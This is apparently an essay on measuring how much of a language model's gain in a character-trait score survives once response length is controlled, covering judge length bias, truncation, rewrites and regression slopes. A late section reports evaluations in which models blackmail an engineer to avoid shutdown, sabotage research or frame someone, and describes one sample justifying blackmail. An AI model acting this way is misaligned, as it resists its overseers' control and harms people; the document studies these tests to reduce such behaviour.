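To check the method, 25 people who work in tech compared pairs of answers. The tested answers came from GPT-4 under three instructions, and the table gives the share of comparisons they won.

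| Instruction | People, usual reference | Regression-corrected, usual reference | People, matched reference | GPT-4 as judge, matched reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

When the references were matched for length, GPT-4's verdicts came within about a point of people's. Matching also narrowed the gap in people's choices between the first and last rows from 56 points to 29. Much of their preference for the elaborate answers was therefore associated with length.

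Hu and colleagues argue that regression is an unreliable correction because it gave the concise answers a 35.2% win rate, compared with 10.8% when people judged them. This comparison is unfair because the regression predicts the result at equal length, while those people saw answers of very different lengths. When people judged answers against matched references, the regression's predictions differed from their choices by about 6, 2 and 10 points. Matching still comes closer to people's choices, partly because it has GPT-4 and the people judge the same pairs.

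The researchers also applied AdapAlpaca to three sizes of the Tülu 2 model, before and after preference training, which made answers 39% to 45% longer. Training raised the win rate by 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 points against the usual references, and by 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points against references of similar length, so between 68% and 84% of the gain remained.

The judge never compares the trained model with the untrained one, so this is not the effect of training at equal length. Each model is compared with GPT-4 answers matched to its own length, so a model that starts writing more is also compared with longer references. The length intervals are also wide. An answer of 190 words is compared with references averaging 146 words, while one of 210 words is compared with references averaging 355. The longer references are much harder to beat. They won 47% of comparisons with the usual GPT-4 answers, while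 the shorter ones won 21%. The smallest Tülu model's average length rose from 204 words to 283, so many of its answers probably moved into the interval with longer references, and matching may have understated its gain.

### When the two models rarely overlap

A developer could drop the references and pair the old model's responses directly with new ones of the same length. This works badly if training has changed length a lot. Suppose the old model averages 100 words with a standard deviation of 30, and the new one averages 240 with a standard deviation of 40. If the two lengths follow bell curves and vary independently, only about 6 prompts in 1,000 will produce two responses within 16 words of each other.

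Those six are also unusual, because the old model wrote far more than it normally does and the new one far less. The old model's responses may contain more substance than usual, which would hide a real gain, or more padding, which would exaggerate one. Drawing many responses to each prompt produces more matches, but they still come from the old model's longest responses and the new model's shortest. Matching estimates the effect at equal length for the cases that overlap, which may be too few to describe either model.

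Sometimes two models have no responses of equal length to compare. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) compares a vision-language model trained to be concise with eight outside models, and reports no length-controlled comparison for one of them, Qwen3.5-4B, because it never answered concisely. The paper also checks whether the trained model's answers were shorter on average only because it refused more often, and finds that refusals explained at most 1.8% of the difference. A developer should run the same check before matching responses by length, since a refusal is short for a different reason than a concise answer.

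### Asking for a length

If the models don't produce responses of equal length by themselves, a developer can ask them to. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) asked four models to summarize 200 Guardian science articles, each in a tenth of the article's length, but the summaries still differed in length.

| Model | First drafts within 10% of target | Median first draft as share of target | Average attempts needed |
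|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 60% | 93% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 50% | 91% | 4.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 20% | 77% | 2.8 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7% | 23% | 5.1 |

Most of the summaries that missed the target length were too short. The prompt asked for "at most" the target number of words, so a summary a quarter of that length still complies.

The researchers then enforced the target with a program that counted the words in each draft. If a draft missed the target, the program gave the model the count, the target and the difference, and the model tried again. After five failures, the program started a new conversation with a lower stated limit. If no draft had met the target after 100 attempts, it stopped and kept the closest one. This happened for only 4 of the 800 summaries.

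Four judges compared the summaries in pairs, in both orders, and had to pick a winner. The longer summary won about 74% of the time with the first drafts and about 57% after the loop, with a range of 54.7% to 59.1% across the judges. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict fell from .25 to .16. On average, the winner was 13 or 14 words longer before the loop and about one word longer after it.

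The drop from 74% to 57% doesn't measure length bias alone. GLM-4.5-Air was in half of the pairs, and its typical first draft was less than a quarter of the target length, so it must have left out much of the article. A judge has good reason to prefer the other summary. The loop also let models with short drafts add "more important details", so it evened out content along with length.

### What might the remaining 57% mean?

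If length were unrelated to the verdicts, the longer summary would win half the time. Zarei and colleagues conclude that what remains is more likely to reflect content than wordiness. Their figures could also mean that the judges' preference about length stayed the same but the summaries differed less in length.

A rough calculation shows why. Before the loop, the longer summary wins 74% of the time and loses 26%, so the winner's average lead in length is 48% of the typical difference between the two summaries (assuming that the size of the difference doesn't affect who wins). A lead of 13 or 14 words therefore implies a typical difference of about 28 words. After the loop, the winner's lead is 14% of the typical difference, so a lead of one word implies a difference of about 7. The longer summary's win rate was 24 points above 50% with a difference of 28 words before the loop, and 7 points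 above 50% with a difference of 7 words after it, which is about one point per word both times. The figure for after the loop is very uncertain, because the paper rounds the lead to one word.

Even if the preference per word is unchanged, it may not be a bias. Seven words are enough to mention another finding, and the judges may have rewarded that finding rather than the length. No person judged the summaries, so the study can't show whether the preference was justified.

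The 57% may also be closer to 50% because some verdicts depended on the order of the summaries. After the loop, swapping the order changed the winner in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and on where the article appeared in the prompt. A judge that picks by position favors the longer summary in one order and the shorter one in the other. If the 57% includes such verdicts, the preference was stronger in the pairs where the judge picked the same summary in both orders.

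Developers who compare two models at equal length are likely to face the same difficulty, because removing an obvious difference leaves more close calls. Zarei and colleagues reduced it by letting the judge declare a tie and having it first write a reflection on each summary, as in EigenBench. Together, these steps cut disagreement between verdicts in the two orders by 44% to 65% when the judges compared summaries on separate criteria.

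### Which length to ask for, and what it costs

A summary's target length can be based on the length of its source, but an answer to a dilemma has no source text. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) sets the target for each prompt at the length of the shortest answer from three strong models. A developer could similarly use the length of the shorter of the old and new models' usual answers. That would mostly shorten the new model's answers, so a second test at the longer of the two lengths would be useful, since it would lengthen the old model's answers instead.

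*LIFEBench* (2025), a test of how well models follow length instructions, found them generally unreliable, especially when the requested text was long. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, attribute part of the problem to counting. They asked three small models how long their own summaries were, and the errors grew with the length of the text. They then inserted a running count at the ends of sentences as the models wrote. On summaries of government reports, this cut Qwen3-8B's average error from 61 words to 21 and barely changed the quality score. On general questions, the models sometimes gave worse answers in order to meet the target, until the researchers trained them to use the count. A model with nothing left to add may also pad its response to reach the target.

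### Does character survive a request for brevity?

Most users never ask for a response of a particular length. Evidence from other kinds of behavior suggests that asking for one could also change a model's character. If it does, we can learn little from the result about the character the model has by default.

*Phare* (2025), a safety test, found that most models spread more misinformation when told to be concise. Correcting a user's false belief takes words, and a candid model might drop the correction if it has to be brief. The judges were language models and might have marked short answers down, so the researchers reviewed 50 verdicts on answers given with the instruction and 50 on answers given without it. They found three errors in each group, so there was no sign of this bias, although a sample of 100 could miss a small one.

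Asking for short answers can also help one model more than another. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, took 115 benchmark problems on which small models had done better than large ones and asked for very short answers, under 50 words for mathematics. The large models' accuracy rose by 26 points, while the small models' fell by 3. The large models moved ahead on two of the five benchmarks. Because Hakim picked problems on which the large models were failing, many other changes to the prompt might also have helped them. Still, asking for brevity can reverse a ranking, so it isn't a neutral way to remove the effect of length.

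Trained behavior can persist under a length limit, as it did in the model that Han trained to give warnings. But a warning is narrower than reflectiveness and easier to fit into a short response.

If the new model still scores higher when both models write 80 words, its gain can't come only from writing more. If the difference disappears, the developer can't tell whether the gain came from padding, needed more than 80 words to show, or was suppressed by the length instruction.

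### Cutting the longer response short

Truncating existing responses takes less work than asking for new ones. The developer scores only the first 80 words, say, of every response. The original prompt didn't mention a limit, so a length request can't have changed the model's behavior. But truncation removes the end of longer responses, which is often the conclusion.

Truncation is particularly bad for judging reflectiveness. It cuts off the verdict of a model that considers both sides first, making it look indecisive, but removes only the reasons of a model that opens with its verdict. The judge may also mark the text down for being unfinished, since the judges in Soumik's truncation test nearly always preferred the complete answer.

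The opposite happens in the dilemma about the colleague's false hours. The long answer begins with the entire short one, so cutting the long answer to 80 words makes the two identical. The measured difference falls from 15 points to zero, although 10 of the 15 points came from the useful paragraph about the woman's own risk.

Truncation does less damage if the opening contains most of what the judge is looking for. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on preference data after cutting every response short. On one dataset, the model picked the better response 75.9% of the time when trained on full responses, 76.4% when trained on the first 40% of each response, and 69.9% when trained on the first quarter. So the opening is usually enough to tell which response people preferred. The rest may still matter, because a response that starts well probably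 also ends well. The study didn't look at character, and Qi, Qiu and colleagues warn that training on openings may improve test scores while moving a model further from what people value.

Truncation estimates the difference between the models' first 80 words. A developer can learn more by scoring both models at several cut points, always at the end of a sentence. If the new model is already ahead after 80 words, its later text can't have caused that lead. If it pulls ahead only near the end, the developer should read the endings to see whether they contain conclusions or repetition.

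### Rewriting one response

The remaining design keeps one response and changes its length, which comes closest to measuring the padding effect. These 47 words come from the short answer to the dilemma:

> I may be wrong about his reasons, so I would first ask about them and listen. Then I would tell him what you saw and give him until Friday to raise it himself. If he refuses, I would report it, because other people are covering his shifts.

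An editor who has to keep every step and every fact could condense them to 28:

> Ask him why, then tell him what you saw. Give him until Friday to raise it, and report it if he refuses, because others are covering his shifts.

An editor who has to add words but no advice could pad them to 64:

> I may be wrong about his reasons, and situations like this are rarely simple, so I would first ask about them and listen with an open mind. Then I would calmly tell him what you saw and give him until Friday to raise it himself. If he refuses, I would report it, difficult as that may feel, because other people are covering his shifts.

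The condensed version keeps the plan, the deadline and the reason for reporting, but drops the admission that the adviser may be wrong. A check for facts and numbers would not detect this loss, but it matters when scoring reflectiveness. The padded version keeps everything and adds three phrases and an adverb, none of which gives the woman a new reason or doubt. However, a judge scoring care might fairly credit "difficult as that may feel". A rewrite meant to change only length can therefore still change the substance relevant to some traits.

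### Rewriting twice

*RATE* tries to cancel these unwanted changes by comparing two rewrites with each other. For a response that starts out long, the effect of length is

score(shortened, then lengthened) − score(shortened)

and for one that starts out short it is

score(lengthened) − score(lengthened, then shortened)

The researchers keep the two averages separate as well as combining them, because shortening long responses may matter more or less than lengthening short ones. A developer whose trained model has become wordy mainly needs the average for shortening.

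An example with typing errors shows how the cancellation works. The researchers added errors to film reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite them to begin with a consonant. It also corrected the spelling without being asked. A reward model gave one such review −7.6, its rewrite −5.6, and a rewrite of that rewrite, which began with a vowel again, −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite makes an opening vowel appear to lower the score by 2 points. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, which is zero.

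In a second test, the researchers used a program that rates how positive a text is, and its ratings should not depend on length. As they increased the share of long positive reviews and short negative ones in the sample, a simple comparison of long and short reviews showed a growing effect of length, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero. On real reward models, RATE also gave much smaller estimates of the effect of length than the simple comparison, and the researchers suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons.

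That conclusion assumes that the rewriter makes the same unwanted changes whether it is lengthening or shortening, and that those changes add the same amount to the score at either length. The first assumption is doubtful for length, because a rewriter can shorten a text by deleting words but has to invent something to lengthen it. If condensing the advice above removes the adviser's doubt, a second rewrite can't recover it and may put a stock phrase in its place.

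One of the paper's samples shows a related problem. The original answer lists "smaller form factors available" as an advantage of solid-state drives. After lengthening and shortening, the answer still explains that the smaller size suits compact devices. The reward rose from 0.134 to 0.174 with the first rewrite and fell only to 0.163 with the second. RATE's estimate of the length effect is therefore 0.010, compared with 0.040 for a single rewrite. Some of the difference may come from better formatting, which ought to cancel, but some may come from the added explanation. Content that survives the second rewrite cancels along with the errors, so a small estimate doesn't show that the reward is unaffected by the content that usually comes with length.

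*RewardExplainer* (2026) provides more evidence that the direction of a rewrite matters. On a scale from 1 to 10, a judge rated ordinary rewrites 9.4 when they added an attribute and 8.0 when they removed one. A method that first collected evidence about the attribute narrowed the gap, with ratings of 9.6 and 9.3. These are averages over various attributes, so the gap for length could be larger or smaller.

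### What later studies did with rewrites

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used RATE's double rewrites to make pairs that differed in wordiness, then gave them to reward models and language-model judges. The models preferred the wordier version 60.1% of the time. The paper's example of wordiness expands a 10-word sentence on the benefits of exercise to 41 words, adding mentions of jogging, a minimum of 30 minutes a day and lower cortisol. Those are new claims, so a judge that prefers the longer sentence isn't necessarily rewarding padding.

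Condensing is easier to check, because an editor can compare the result against a list of the original's contents. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) examined why two versions of a Gemma judge scored the same texts differently. Length was one of the features most closely related to the gap, so the researchers condensed 24 texts to a median of 69% of their original length, keeping every technical claim and number. The gap barely changed, so length was correlated with it but did not cause it, at least over this range. Both judges could still reward length equally, since that would not affect the gap between them.

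Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, use rewrites to adjust a panel of judges. They prove that, without further assumptions, agreement among judges can't be used to tell whether they share a view of quality or a preference for something like length, so adding judges doesn't solve the problem. In their method, the same judges score a text before and after a rewrite, such as one that removes redundancy but must keep the claims and numbers. The method then gives less weight to the scoring patterns that the rewrites disturb. On 11 of 12 datasets, the adjusted panel matched the reference labels better than the other methods they tested.

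The method assumes that every change in score has a superficial cause. If condensing a response removes its doubts and the reflectiveness score falls, the method will train the panel to give less weight to doubts. To prevent this, a developer would have to add doubts, reasons and acknowledged assumptions to the list of what a rewrite must keep.

Deleting whole sentences avoids some of these problems, because the remaining words are the model's own. Without seeing a response's score, two people could mark the sentences that add nothing to the trait. The judge could then score the response with and without the sentences they both marked. Deleting such sentences from the long answer to the dilemma lowered its score from 75 to 70. The method is slow and misses padding inside useful sentences, but if the two people often disagree about what to mark, the developer learns that the trait needs a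 clearer definition.

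## How much of a measured gain in character is left once length is removed?

No published study of character training appears to report how much of a gain in a trait score remains after adjusting for length. In studies of other kinds of training and other outcomes, the share that remained ranged from 2% to 94%. That range is too wide to provide a typical figure, so a developer has to estimate the share for their own model, judge and trait.

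### Training that mostly taught length

The 2% comes from an early study of preference training, *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained reward models on pairs of better and worse answers, then adjusted Llama 7B models to earn higher rewards. The answers grew longer in all three settings, which were general questions, technical questions and conversation.

To see how much of the higher reward came from length, the researchers sorted the answers by length into groups 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after training within each group. The average of these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each group, is the gain at similar length.

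| Setting | Average tokens, before and after | Gain in reward | Gain at similar length | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 100 to 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Technical questions | 203 to 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |
| Conversation | 59 to 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |

The 2% figure is somewhat uncertain because few answers to the general questions had similar lengths before and after training. Singhal and colleagues also trained a version that had to stay closer to the original model. Its answers averaged 120 tokens, so their lengths overlapped more with those from before training, and 15% of its much smaller gain remained after length was removed. The technical answers were already close to the length limit before training, which probably explains why length contributed less to their gain.

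The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores quality altogether:

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

A panel of OpenAI models compared each trained model's answers with the original model's. On general questions, the model trained only for length won 56% of the time, and the one trained with the ordinary reward won 58%. The figures were 59% and 58% for technical questions, and 64% and 63% for conversation.

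Another test suggests that the panel did not simply prefer longer answers. On general questions, the longest of eight answers from the original model averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time. The model trained for length won more often, though its answers averaged 118 tokens. The same happened in conversation, but not on technical questions. Training for length must therefore have changed something else too. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for straying from the original model discouraged repetition, which pushed the model towards more descriptive answers.

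These models are small and old, and the reward model for general questions picked the better answer only 61.5% of the time, so the shares in the table are weak evidence about current training. Training still tends to make responses longer, though. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) reports that a model trained without length control wrote substantially longer responses than versions trained with it, and responses also grew longer in the medical training with checklists.

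### Role-play without a length penalty

Responses can also grow longer when models are rewarded for playing a character. In *CPO*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models to converse as fictional and historical figures, and used Qwen 2.5 72B to score the responses. Without a length penalty, the average response reached the 128-token limit within a few training steps.

The length penalty begins at 68 tokens, grows steadily to 0.47 at 128 tokens, and jumps to 1 for anything longer. Since rewards run from 0 to 1, a response over the limit earns nothing. With the penalty, length stayed well under control throughout training.

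Ye and colleagues also tried direct preference optimization, the algorithm used in *Open Character Training*, and those models also wrote up to the length limit. They scored high on CharacterEval, a Chinese role-play test, and the researchers suspect that length inflated those scores. In the better of two such runs with Qwen 2.5 7B, the score for varied expression rose from 2.90 to 3.52 and the one for empathy from 3.12 to 3.41, but human-likeness fell from 3.57 to 3.21. Length may have raised some of these scores and lowered others, but the paper gives no adjusted figures to show by how much.

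### One gain, three answers

An example with invented numbers shows how much the answer depends on the method. Suppose a judge rates reflectiveness from 1 to 10. Training raises a model's average score from 5.0 to 6.5, a gain of 1.5 points, while its average response grows from 200 words to 320. The developer estimates in three ways how much the score rises with each extra word, then multiplies each estimate by the 120 extra words to calculate how much of the gain is due to length.

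| Source of the slope | Points per word | Gain attributed to length | Gain left | Share attributed to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses from both models, pooled | 0.010 | 1.20 | 0.30 | 80% |
| Responses within each model | 0.006 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 48% |
| Randomly assigned verbosity instructions | 0.003 | 0.36 | 1.14 | 24% |

The pooled slope comes from fitting one line to all the responses without telling the regression which model wrote them. That line has to fit two patterns at once. Within each model, scores rise by 0.006 points per word. Between the two models, the averages differ by 1.5 points over 120 words, or 0.0125 points per word. If there are equally many responses from each model, and each model's lengths have a standard deviation of about 47 words, then 62% of the variance in length lies between the models. The pooled slope is the average of the two patterns, weighted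 by their shares of the variance:

0.62 × 0.0125 + 0.38 × 0.006 = 0.010

The 0.0125 includes everything that training did to the score. If longer responses scored no higher than shorter ones within either model, the pooled slope would still be about 0.0077, and the developer would attribute 62% of the gain to length. The pooled slope describes how well length predicts scores in the mixed set of responses, but it can't separate the effect of length from the effect of training.

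Adding a term for the model to the regression solves that problem and gives the second slope, which measures only how much higher a model's longer responses score than its own shorter ones. The remaining 0.78 points estimate the equal-length effect. However, prompt difficulty can still distort this slope unless the developer compares only responses to the same prompt, and the adjustment still removes credit for any extra substance in the longer responses.

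The 0.006 points per word could also be an average of two different slopes. Suppose each extra word is associated with a rise of 0.004 points in the old model's responses and 0.008 in the new model's. The new model would then lead by 0.54 points at 200 words and by 1.02 at 320. Length accounts for 64% of the gain in the first comparison and 32% in the second, so the developer should report both results.

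For the third slope, the developer randomly assigns each prompt an instruction to answer briefly or in detail. If the detailed responses average 200 words more and score 0.6 points higher, the slope is 0.6 / 200 = 0.003 points per word. Because the assignment is random, difficult prompts can't explain the difference. This slope measures how the score changes when someone asks the model to write more.

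In this example, words that the model adds on request raise the score half as much as the extra words in its naturally longer responses. That could happen because a model's naturally longer responses often contain more substance, while a model told to write more has to pad. Real results could easily show the opposite if the instruction leads the model to include considerations it would normally leave out.

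The 24% also doesn't isolate the effect of padding. Some of the requested words will be useful, so the slope may overstate how much padding raises scores. It may also understate the effect if the developer trained the model on the judge's scores, because that training will have favored the kinds of padding this judge scores highest, and a general request for detail doesn't select for them. Deleting padding from the new model's own responses would measure the effect more directly.

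### How certain is the remainder?

The gain and the slope are both estimates, so error in either one affects the remaining gain. Suppose the 95% confidence interval is 1.3 to 1.7 for the gain and 0.001 to 0.005 for the slope estimated from the verbosity instructions. Length then accounts for between 0.12 and 0.60 points of the gain. If the two errors are independent, the remaining gain is 1.14 points, with a 95% interval of about 0.83 to 1.45.

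The errors may be related, because both estimates can use the same prompts. The bootstrap allows for this. The developer draws a new set of prompts at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and keeps all the responses to each prompt together. The developer then recalculates the gain that remains once length is removed. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results give the interval. Drawing individual responses instead would usually make the interval too narrow, because responses to the same prompt tend to be similar.

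None of this accounts for the choice of slope. The three methods leave between 0.30 and 1.14 points of the gain, a range probably wider than the interval around any one estimate. Because the methods measure different things, it is better to report the second and third separately than to average all three, giving each its own interval and a note of what it measures.

A developer who chooses a method of adjusting for length after seeing the results can pick one that gives the conclusion they want. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* fixed its length adjustment, along with the rest of its evaluation, on 1 May 2026, before any models were tested. The same precaution would work for a trait score.

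The within-model method is also weaker when lengths differ this much, because the two models have few responses of similar length. If each model's lengths follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 47 words, only about a tenth of its responses fall on the other model's side of the 260-word midpoint. The comparison at equal length therefore depends mostly on assuming that score changes with length in a straight line. A plot of score against length for each model would show how little the two sets overlap.

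Percentages can also mislead. If the gain had been 0.3 points instead of 1.5, length would account for 120% of it under the third method. If training made responses shorter, a positive slope would make the adjusted gain larger than the original. Points are easier to interpret in such cases, and the developer should always report them along with the average lengths.

### The closest published figures

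The 94% comes from a study that did train a character trait, although the researchers applied the adjustment to a side effect. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, took 1,617 real conversations, rewrote the responses to be warmer without changing their content, and trained five models, including GPT-4o, on them. The warm models made more mistakes on questions about facts, medicine and conspiracy theories, and their error rates rose by an average of 7.43 percentage points.

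Warmth training shortened the models' responses from an average of 877 characters to 734. Error rates fell by 0.32 points for each additional 100 characters of response, so the shorter responses could account for only about half a point of the increase in errors. In a regression that included length, warmth training raised error rates by 6.99 points.

The researchers measured warmth without a judge, by comparing the probability a small language model assigns to the text after "The friend said" and after "The stranger said". Their length adjustment applies to the errors, so it doesn't show how much of the gain in warmth would remain once length is accounted for.

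They also trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Error rates ranged from 13 points lower to 3 points higher than the original models', which is good evidence that warmth, rather than fine-tuning alone, caused the mistakes. A developer could use a similar control for length by training a second copy of the model on responses that are as long as those in the character data but don't show the trait. If that copy's reflectiveness score also rises, the gain can't all be attributed to the character data. But the experiment with a length-only reward suggests that the copy may learn to write better as well as longer responses, so part of its gain could be real.

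*PRISM-X* (2026) studied models fine-tuned on users' preferences. Fine-tuning made responses substantially longer and raised their scores for relationship-seeking by 0.63 points, sycophancy by 0.50 and specificity by 0.46, on a scale from 1 to 10. These estimates control for conversation domain and differences between participants, but not for length. The researchers did adjust for length when they analyzed which models people preferred, and people still favored the model personalized to them. However, length could affect the trait scores differently.

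The best figures for scores that resemble trait scores come from tests in which the prompt assigned the model a role. In the Qwen models that Ji and colleagues tested, 30% to 48% of the gains in expert depth and procedural fidelity remained after removing the effect of length, depending on the score and the method. Prompting changes a model differently from training, so these shares are only weak evidence of what a developer might find after training.

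*Open Character Training* does not report a gain adjusted for length. It does offer another sign that training worked, because different models became more alike in the traits they preferred to express. Maiya and colleagues ranked these traits for each of three models, and the average correlation between the rankings rose from .44 to .87. But all three models learned from the same teacher, so they may have converged on its typical response length as well as its character.

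### Choices that leave no room for extra words

A developer can avoid some of these problems by adding a test in which the model writes nothing for a judge to score. Minder and colleagues used two such tests on the models whose initial training included short reflections on values. Each question in ConstitutionEval has four possible answers, only one of which complies with the constitution. In AIRiskDilemmas, the model chooses between two actions. For example, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug, and can either report them or hide them so that patients keep getting the drug.

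The researchers measured the probability the model gave each option, without asking it to explain itself. They shuffled the options in case the model favored one position, and left out dilemmas that an audit found to be mislabeled. They chose this method partly because models of this size often hedge or refuse when they answer freely. A judge might credit a hedge such as "there are many sides to weigh" as reflective, but a hedge can't raise the score when only the option probabilities count.

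Some models saw the reflections throughout their initial training, while others saw them only in its final stage. All were then fine-tuned on the same 300,000 conversations, in which the assistant's answers include a first-person reflection. The models that saw the reflections throughout scored about 14 percentage points higher on the harder ConstitutionEval questions and chose the risky action in the dilemmas about 19 points less often. Since every model learned to answer from the same examples, a judge reading their answers might have noticed much less difference.

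Forced choices also have weaknesses. The options may differ in length even though the model only picks one, so a developer should check that the better option isn't usually the longer one. Models can also fail to follow the format. After further training on chemistry texts, these models could no longer answer with a single letter, and the researchers had to supply the beginning of the answer.

A more serious limitation is that a choice reveals little about how the model reached it. In the dilemma about the colleague's false hours, a model could choose "talk to him first" after careful thought or because it has learned that talking is usually the safe option. The test therefore measures value-grounding better than reflectiveness. To test reflectiveness, a developer could write two responses of equal length to the same prompt, one that includes a real doubt and one that repeats an earlier point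 instead, and check whether training makes the model more likely to produce the first.

### What does the model do under temptation?

Another kind of test records what a model does. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used three such tests to improve its Claude models. Each test gives the model a goal and an unethical way to achieve it, then counts how often the model acts unethically. In one, the model learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, and could blackmail the engineer. The other two involve sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

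Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average. The researchers trained it on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant resisting similar temptations, but this only reduced the rate to 15%. They then generated new transcripts with an added instruction, such as one to think carefully and be open about uncertainty, and removed the instruction before training. The assistant in these transcripts behaved just as well, but more often explained its decision in terms of ethics and values. Training on the best set reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set reduced it to about 1%.

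A set of advice conversations did equally well with about 1/28 as much text. In each conversation, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives a thoughtful answer in line with the constitution. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better. When the researchers skipped that step, the misbehavior rate was 19%.

This is good evidence that training a model to give reflective, value-based advice can change its conduct. Length can't have inflated the result directly, because it doesn't count toward the test scores. It may still have affected training, since answers that explain their values are probably longer, and longer examples might teach more. The researchers got similar results when they repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each set, but the transcripts could still have differed in length.

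In one sample in the appendix, a model chooses blackmail and justifies it in about 80 words. In another, a model trained on the advice conversations considers five options in roughly 500 words and accepts the shutdown. A judge would surely rate the second response as more reflective, but a developer who saw only the two ratings couldn't tell how much of the difference came from the extra length. The blackmail test doesn't score the explanations, and it shows a real change in behavior.

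### When the tests agree or disagree with the trait score

If the trait score, the forced choices and the behavior all improve, training has changed more than the length of the responses. But the forced choices and the behavior can't show how much of the gain in the trait score would remain without the added length. There is no way to convert a fall in the misbehavior rate from 22% to 3% into points for reflectiveness, and a model could behave much better even if padding accounts for half of the gain in its trait score.

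Agreement is also weak evidence if the developer trained on the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on scenarios similar to the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations. The advice conversations are stronger evidence because they look nothing like the tests.

If the trait score rises and the other results don't change, length becomes a more likely explanation, but there are others. The model may already have been close to the best possible score on the other tests. Claude Opus 4.5 scores 0% on the misalignment tests, so further training couldn't improve that score. Or the trait may not affect the choice being tested. In the study of people solving trick puzzles, those who solved more puzzles planned more checks but didn't reach different decisions. A model might likewise become better at explaining a dilemma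 and still recommend the same action.

If the model's behavior improved but its trait score did not change, that would suggest the judge is missing the improvement. This could happen if training made the model both more principled and more concise, and the judge lowered the score for brevity by as much as it raised it for substance.

A developer with several trained versions of a model can test a length correction by checking whether it makes the scores better at predicting behavior. Kutasov and colleagues found that versions of Claude with higher scores on open-ended questions about the constitution also did better on the blackmail test. Some versions had trained on much more text than others, which could have improved both results, so the correlation doesn't show that either result is a good measure of the other. A developer could avoid this problem by comparing a dozen versions that trained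 on the same amount of text but give responses of different lengths. If the length-adjusted scores predict behavior better than the original scores do, the correction has probably removed some of the reward for padding, but if they predict it worse, the correction has probably removed substance as well.
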